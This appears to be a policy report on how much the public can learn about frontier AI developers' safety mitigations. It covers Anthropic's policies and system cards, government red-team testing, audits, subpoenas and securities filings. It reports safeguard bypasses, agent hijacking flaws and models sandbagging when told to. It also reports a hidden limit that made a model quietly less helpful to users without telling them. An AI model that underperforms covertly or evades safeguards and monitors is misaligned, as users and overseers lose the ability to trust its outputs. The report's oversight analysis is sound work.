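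When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it released version 3.0 of the voluntary policy. It explained at length why it was making the most important change, dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally. But it did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes, including 27 that it gave no hint of. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to justify this removal, because the voluntary policy is not its framework under the law.

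Anthropic is also the only one of the twelve companies that publishes marked-up copies of its revisions. It did so for five of the eight revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the summaries published with it fully identified only three.

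Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Its changelog is itemised, but readers cannot check it because the first three versions are no longer on Anthropic's website for compliance documents. In March 2026, Anthropic revised its risk tiers to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". It revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research in June and again in July. The changelog does not show whether Anthropic raised or lowered the tiers or the threshold. Readers can partly reconstruct the July change because Anthropic made it to match version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and published a marked-up copy of that version.

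### What the public can learn about Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's documents on two models show how much a system card can add to a framework. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

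The system card describes the model's capabilities in detail. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of a biology exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 to work on scenarios about rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier model Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

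Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what result would have shown that it had. The test figures are precise, but outsiders cannot see exactly how Anthropic used them to reach its decision.

Two of Anthropic's mitigations show what outsiders can learn about the safeguards themselves: the cybersecurity filter on Fable and the alignment training of the model that Fable and Mythos share.

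After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls because of a technique for getting past the model's safeguards. Simula reports that the controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company shut both models down worldwide. Anthropic restored them with a new classifier, a filter that recognises and blocks certain content. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier stops the technique "in over 99% of cases".

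This is a rare measurement of a mitigation, but it covers only one known technique on an earlier version. It also doesn't show how well the filter would hold up against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic may also have changed the filter since July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes safeguards that stop the model from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

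Outsiders know more about the results of the alignment training than about the training itself. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the Fable 5 release, notes that Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos 5 for alignment but did not disclose its training data or methods. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training section of the 5.2 card and those of earlier cards. The 5.2 card also covers honesty, escapes from sandboxes, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task) and tests by the UK AI Security Institute. All of this describes how the finished model behaves, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the model's good behaviour comes from the alignment training.

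The table compares this information with what SB 53 requires a large developer to publish about a frontier model.

| Question | Cybersecurity filter | Alignment training | Does SB 53 require an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer address the risk? | Yes, misuse of the model for hacking | Yes, and Anthropic rates the remaining risk from misalignment as low | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic, through a summary of the risk assessment |
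| What kind of mitigation did it use? | A classifier, at least in Fable 5 | Fine-tuning | Only as far as the developer's framework promises one |
| How did it build the mitigation? | Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Fable 5 | Anthropic did not disclose the data or methods for Mythos 5 | No |
| How well does the mitigation work? | Over 99% against one technique, in Fable 5 | Many tests of the finished model, but no separate measure of the training | Only a summary of the risk assessment's results |

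Most of the detail in the 5.2 card is therefore voluntary. A few paragraphs on the biology exercise would probably have satisfied SB 53. The law may not have required even those, since the model may fall below the law's computing threshold. The EU code may not have required a public summary either. Anthropic would probably have released a system card without these rules, as it did before they took effect.

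Anthropic also volunteers information about models that only its staff can use, though SB 53 requires only a confidential summary to the state for these models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under its voluntary policy, includes a public appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of models, how it evaluates the monitors and what their limitations are. The report also argues that the training processes for the models it covers are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a severe hidden misalignment. That argument depends on how Anthropic trained the models, which neither SB 53 nor the public part of the EU code requires a company to explain.

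### A safeguard that users could not see

Volunteering details can draw criticism, as Anthropic's 319-page system card for Fable 5 did. The card disclosed that the company had limited the model's effectiveness on requests to help build frontier language models, such as requests to design training infrastructure. Anthropic did not want its model to speed up the developers most willing to break its terms of service. But users would not have known when the limit was affecting their answers, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

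AI researchers objected that the model could sabotage their work without their knowledge. Anthropic told Wired that it would make the safeguard visible. Willison quotes the company's statement: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows that the company had revised its description of the safeguard by 11 June, two days after releasing the model.

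Outsiders could object this quickly because Anthropic had described precisely what the safeguard did. If it had written only that it "applies safeguards against misuse", it would probably still have met SB 53's requirements and avoided the criticism.

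## Government testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

Readers of a system card usually have to take the company's word that a filter works, but government testers can attack the filter themselves, sometimes before the public can use the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for this testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is mainly responsible for it in Britain. Neither can force a developer to provide a model for testing.

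British testers have seen more of how some companies build their safeguards than any law requires the companies to disclose publicly, but they have published little of it. In 2026 the US government reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and for a few weeks it also asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI.

### How a testing arrangement works

Testing begins with a written agreement between the developer and the testing body. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. These gave government testers access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on reducing the models' risks. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also apply before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*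 (2026) reports that the department had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's plans for AI.

The developer then supplies a model, and the version it chooses limits what testers can learn. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious, testers who have only the finished product cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or refuses to share it. A "helpful-only" version, which follows even dangerous instructions, would show which is true. If that version gives a good answer, the safety of the product depends entirely on its mitigations.

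Testers can find weaknesses faster if they know how the developer designed the safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two governments. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the company gave UK AISI helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, and its internal policy on biological content. UK AISI could also read the chain of thought of the model that monitors conversations for misuse. OpenAI switched off some mitigations on test accounts so that testers could attack the others separately.

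Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Testers received model versions with and without safeguards, documents on how the safeguards fit together, and the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave their messages.

Some of this information describes how the safeguards were built. A tester who has read the content policy knows how the company distinguishes a vaccine researcher's question from one asked by someone planning a poisoning. Anyone else would have to infer this from thousands of the model's answers.

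Testers report weaknesses to the developer privately so that it can fix them before attackers find them. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's biological safeguards, and OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforces its policies and training its classifiers further.

A developer may later describe the tests in its system card, where it chooses what to include, and the government may publish its own report. UK AISI often pools its results across companies, which makes them easier to publish without exposing any one company's weaknesses.

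### What testers have found

In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. This was the first joint test announced by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. They reported that testers could get past the built-in safeguards in most cases, and that other companies' models had the same problem. Their report showed how well the safeguards worked, but revealed almost nothing about how Anthropic had built them.

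In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session, and CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic wrote that same month that one weakness the government testers found led it to restructure its safeguards, because patching that weakness alone would have left related ones open.

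OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 shows how testers can assess mitigations separately. UK AISI found several ways past the model's own refusals, but a separate monitor then flagged the dangerous answers. One attack got past every layer, and OpenAI wrote that it was fixing the problem. It added that anyone developing such an attack on an ordinary account would have triggered many warnings and eventually been banned. These results suggest that the monitor was stronger than the refusal training, which a single success rate for the whole product would have hidden. But this is OpenAI's summary, and readers cannot compare it with the reports that UK AISI sent.

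UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of work on more than 30 systems, gives the broadest public picture of government testing. The testers found weaknesses in every tested system's safeguards, although the best safeguards had become much harder to break. For some kinds of dangerous request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for a model released six months earlier.

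This is useful evidence that mitigations can improve quickly. It is less useful for choosing between products, because the institute set out to show trends, not to compare particular models or developers. The 40-fold figure also doesn't show what the second developer did differently. That developer might have trained its model on better examples of refusals, or added a filter without changing the training.

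Governments have been more willing to publish results for named Chinese models. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop or carry out cyberattacks.

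GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and test it without an agreement with the developer. Testers have no reason to protect the developer's trade secrets, but they receive no design documents and may have no one to report weaknesses to.

### What a test can and cannot show

Testing can uncover problems that the developer does not know about. OpenAI could not have described the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a filing before CAISI found them. Testers can also discover that a mitigation works less well than described, for instance because the product uses an older version of a filter than the one in the system card.

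Testers can also measure the danger that a mitigation is supposed to reduce. In one UK AISI study, people without scientific training used leading models to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Their odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times those of a group that used only the internet. A developer's description of its refusal training would not show how much danger the model would pose if that training failed.

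It is much harder to infer how a model was built from how it behaves. Kimi K3 attempted cyberattacks during the tests, but Moonshot may have trained it to refuse and failed, or may never have tried. The two cases would look the same to a tester, but the difference would matter a great deal to a researcher who wanted to know whether refusal training works against this kind of misuse.

Good results leave doubts too. Suppose testers send 300 dangerous requests to a chatbot and it refuses all of them. A chatbot that fails on 1% of such requests would still pass this test about 5% of the time, and with a million users it would fail often. The testers might also have missed the languages or topics where the refusals are weakest.

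A model may also behave differently during a test. UK AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. It had seen no evidence that they did so without being told, but its report covers only models released up to October 2025.

The September 2025 accounts suggest that testers can overcome part of this problem by studying the design as well as the behaviour. However, the access that OpenAI and Anthropic describe mostly covers filters and monitors outside the model, and does not appear to include the examples and rewards the companies used to train it. Even the best-informed government testers may therefore know fairly little about how a company taught its chatbot to refuse, although they may know a lot about how it screens the chatbot's answers.

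### From a safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He also promised that CAISI would evaluate AI systems and keep them secure.

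The testing continued, but the government's arrangements for it became unstable. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reports that the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, then removed the details from its website without explanation. The removal does not show that the department cancelled the agreements. The article also reports that several federal officials had questioned whether the government should hold unreleased models, since foreign spies might try to steal them.

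CAISI also lost two directors within months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the post for four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the unit still had no permanent leader in November. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

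By then it was also called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials there could change or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence.

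Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out the center's responsibilities, which include running the agreements and giving developers feedback on their models. An administration can therefore reduce the center's role without asking Congress.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a second process for testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the lead agencies. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

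The order describes a process with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners, which use the model early to strengthen the security of services such as power and banking.

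Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. The government must accept suitable terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and non-disclosure.

The order's section on testing covers what a model can do and does not mention safeguards. A company would therefore not have to say whether it had trained its model to refuse hacking requests, or how. The table compares this process with the older arrangements.

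| | CAISI's agreements | UK AISI's testing | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the government compel a developer to take part? | No | No | No |
| What testers examine | Risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and sometimes safeguards | Similar risks, safeguards, loss of control and effects on society | Advanced hacking ability |
| When they can test | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
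| Who learns the results | The developer, and sometimes the public | The developer, and the public mostly through pooled results | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments. It also recommends public criteria for choosing trusted partners. These changes would make the process more reliable but would not make the test results public.

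### The framework that the government kept secret

The agencies had 60 days to write a voluntary framework to carry out the order. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, they met the deadline. The White House announced this on 3 August but did not release the text. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also did not disclose what the tests would measure or when companies would start using them. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still secret.

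The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, as Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The two sides reached an agreement that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

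It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on those questions alone, and an attacker could learn which kinds of hacking worry the government most. The reason for keeping the rules of the process secret is less clear. Publishing them would show whether developers must supply a version of the model without mitigations, whether they must explain how those mitigations work, and what officials can do with the answers. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the framework gives the government any detail about how the mitigations are built.

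### The reported halt to CAISI's public reports

A week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews of AI models. Accounts of the story differ slightly. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a pause while the government implemented the order. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an instruction to stop and does not call it temporary.

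The report prompted Ted Budd, a Republican senator, to write to two senior White House officials on 26 June. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and deter businesses from using unsafe Chinese models.

The halt was not complete, at least at first. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it, and the joint findings on Kimi K3 followed later that month. The instruction may have been temporary or covered only some models or subjects. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In a letter of 13 August, he asked Lutnick to explain this and the reported block on CAISI's assessments. By November, the Associated Press was reporting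 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

The public probably lost less information about American companies' mitigations than the headlines suggested. The CAISI evaluations that Budd and Khanna cite all concern Chinese models, and since the joint reports of 2024, the public has learned of findings on American models mainly from the companies. But if CAISI publishes nothing, readers have no independent account to compare with a company's system card. A company could report that government testers had examined its safeguards and describe only the attacks that failed, even if another had worked.

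### Britain loses access and regains it

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute began testing in November 2023 and kept publishing after the reported halt in Washington. In the summer of 2026, for example, it published results on the hacking abilities of two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

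Most of the leading developers are American, and in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models before US agencies had examined them. The stated reason, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was that the administration first wanted to make sure US systems were secure. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

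Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) cites a Politico report that the companies did not object. It adds that Anthropic then limited UK AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The White House's request may therefore not be the only reason British testers did not receive models that autumn.

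A request to let American agencies test first can have the same effect as a ban. If a company finishes a model five weeks before release and US agencies take 30 days, British testers have five days left. They can still test the model after release, but by then any weakness they find is already available to attackers.

The request also shifted work to a weaker institution. CAISI can test biological safeguards as well as hacking, but in September it had a much smaller budget than UK AISI and no permanent director. It would also have had to catch up with British testers, who had been learning about OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards since 2025.

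The administration reversed its decision within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph of 11 October, reports that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without conflicting with the administration. Developers could still refuse to give that access.

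## Auditors, investigators and securities filings

Government testers see only what a developer agrees to show them, and they publish little about named American models. Private auditors and evaluators also see some company records under contract, investigators can demand records, and a company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a long account of its business and risks.

### The White House Accord

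On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a set of voluntary safety promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU code, did not sign this one. A company faces no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

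The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
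- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The list also doesn't specify which records an auditor may see or who will receive the findings, so both will depend on what each company negotiates. The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 will at least produce a redacted public report.

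The roadmap may tell the public more, since companies have promised to announce it. But it describes plans, so a company could announce that it will add a stronger biology filter by June without explaining how it built the current one.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best public example of what a private evaluator can learn. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

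Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

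Readers can see only part of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

### What a conclusion is worth without the evidence

The main evidence that remains public is a benchmark index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The benchmark results alone could therefore support a claim of almost no acceleration or of nearly three times the old rate. METR also based its conclusion on the judgement of people who saw more evidence, although they did not all agree.

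The assessment also gave outsiders a check on a claim Anthropic had already published, which required access to the private version of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that the central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but, as METR suggested, "roughly two" would have told readers more.

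In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can now see that informed people disagree with Anthropic on this point, and roughly by how much.

Readers still cannot judge the hidden evidence for themselves. METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", so an economist might have read the same figures differently. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the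 details were commercially sensitive.

METR was measuring the pace of research here, not the quality of Anthropic's mitigations. If evaluators studied refusal training on the same terms, they might report that it was sound, but the company might redact their reasons. The public would have better evidence of how well the training works but still not know how the company built it. This is quite likely because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to redact its risk reports to protect training methods, among other things.

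### Who controls the evaluator's report

METR published two other reviews of Anthropic's work that autumn, on different terms. METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument about misaligned models.

| Review | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
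|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | To review and edit it | METR approved the final text, which Anthropic put in the system card |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | To veto or redact it | No redactions; minor changes after feedback from Anthropic |
| Pace of research, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | To redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

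Anthropic redacted nothing from the misalignment review, though it could have blocked publication. That may be because the review, which METR called "relatively lightweight," contained fewer secrets. An evaluator who sees more of a company's methods will probably have more to leave out.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. If Anthropic keeps this promise in full, the evaluators could see details of how models are trained that no law now requires a company to publish, such as which refusals the company rewarded and why.

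Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

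Gyges wrote before the November assessment, in which METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a sensitive subject. That contradiction weakens the complaint about independence. The complaint about authority looks stronger, because Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could read, even though METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

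An outside finding is more useful if the developer responds publicly, because the response shows which mitigation failed and what replaced it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for such responses.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 separate findings and narrowed them down in stages:

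- 211 were adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 of these met the study's criteria for a significant risk.
- 154 of the 179, or 86%, had no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

To count, a company's response had to describe a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 findings received such a response. Governments did little better, as the researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy and only one had led to binding action.

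The study measures disclosure at least as much as conduct, so the 86% does not mean that companies ignored 154 warnings. A developer would count as not having responded if it retrained a filter after reading a report but did not announce the change, or announced it without crediting the report. Private fixes do happen. OpenAI's account of its work with UK AISI describes several kinds of repair, but a reader cannot match most of them to a particular report.

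Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone trying to learn about mitigations from their failures. If a university team shows that a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Zulu, and the chatbot refuses the same questions three months later, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the company added Zulu to its refusal training or put a filter in front of the model. Only the training change would suggest that other languages have the same weakness. The researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up. Even brief mandatory replies to each serious finding would produce a public record of what companies changed.

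### Investigators with subpoenas

An investigator does not need a company's consent to obtain documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. These demands are a form of subpoena that agencies use to gather evidence before possible litigation.

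Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises what Curi's source revealed about the demands. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, "safeguarding practices", marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to send demands to other AI organisations and to make executives testify. If those organisations include private evaluators, officials might obtain evidence that a developer had redacted from a public report. According to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026), OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

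The mix of documents makes sense in a consumer protection case, where the agency can act against deceptive claims. If a company advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers, investigators would compare the advertisement with the company's own tests and with what its staff knew. They would need to learn how well the safeguards worked, and might learn how engineers built them if that explained a failure. But the reported list does not mention training methods, and "safeguarding practices" could refer to many things, including refusal datasets and password policies.

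California's October subpoena to OpenAI is narrower and concerns only the security and risks of the company's models. Security includes mitigations such as sandboxes and access controls, which had failed in the Hugging Face intrusion. The public description of the subpoena, like that of the FTC's demands, does not mention alignment training.

Subpoenas can produce internal messages whose writers probably did not expect an investigator to read them, such as an engineer's warning to colleagues that a filter missed half the test questions. The people who draft a Model Report, by contrast, know that officials will read it. Internal messages can reveal why a company chose one design over another, including reasons it would rather not disclose.

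Investigators usually get involved after something has gone wrong, and they ask mainly about that failure. For example, they may learn a great deal about how a sandbox broke without learning anything about refusal training that worked. The public will probably see little of what they find unless the inquiry ends in a lawsuit or a settlement.

Congress could also use subpoenas. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that legislators subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that they read METR's full assessment.

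### What Anthropic told investors

Before a US company can sell shares to the public, it must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on a form called an S-1. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. The filing includes a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for containing little about the risks to everyone else.

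The filing is most precise about who controls the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a trust of financially disinterested members will generally elect a majority of the board, while a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These details help a reader work out who could delay a dangerous model and who could overrule an attempt to delay it.

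Anthropic's S-1 is less informative about safety work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. None of Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways concerns how the company trains its models to be safe.

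Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment. The company told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In August it had told the public only that the speed-up was less than twofold. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to keep its account of a major risk up to date, though the timing may be a coincidence. Like the August report, the amendment disclosed a judgement about risk but not a safety method.

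### Why investors get risks and not methods

Securities law requires companies to disclose material information, which roughly means information a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to buy. If a company makes a chatbot that can answer advanced virology questions, the chance that its biology filter will fail is material, because a failure could bring lawsuits or a government ban. The languages in the chatbot's refusal data are probably not material, and publishing them might even hurt shareholders by helping a competitor.

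Investors who lost money could sue if the company had told them that its filter stopped 99% of attacks when its own tests showed 60%, a remedy that readers of a system card usually lack. The threat of a lawsuit, like California's ban on misleading statements, makes precise claims more trustworthy but also riskier to make. But the SEC does not vouch for what a company files. The cover page of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's "accuracy or adequacy".

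Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus on the risks to the rest of society. That would fix the problem of writing only for investors, but the new prospectus could still list dangers without explaining what the company had done about them.

The State of AI, a commentary site, describes another problem with using investors' rules for this purpose, which is that they are written as if the worst outcome were financial. A company that described catastrophic risk as bluntly as some of its researchers do would give plaintiffs' lawyers and short sellers a signed admission. If it played the risk down, its staff could contradict it, and one of Anthropic's alignment leads had already spoken publicly under his own name.

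## Whistleblowers

A system card or prospectus describes how a company's safeguards are supposed to work, but an employee may know that one of them works badly, was introduced late or does not exist.

Suppose the developer of a chatbot that can answer advanced virology questions writes that a filter screens every reply for instructions on growing viruses. An engineer there might know that the company added the filter three weeks after release, or that a manager turned it off for large customers because it slowed the chatbot down. Outside testers could miss both facts if the filter was working on their account when they tested it.

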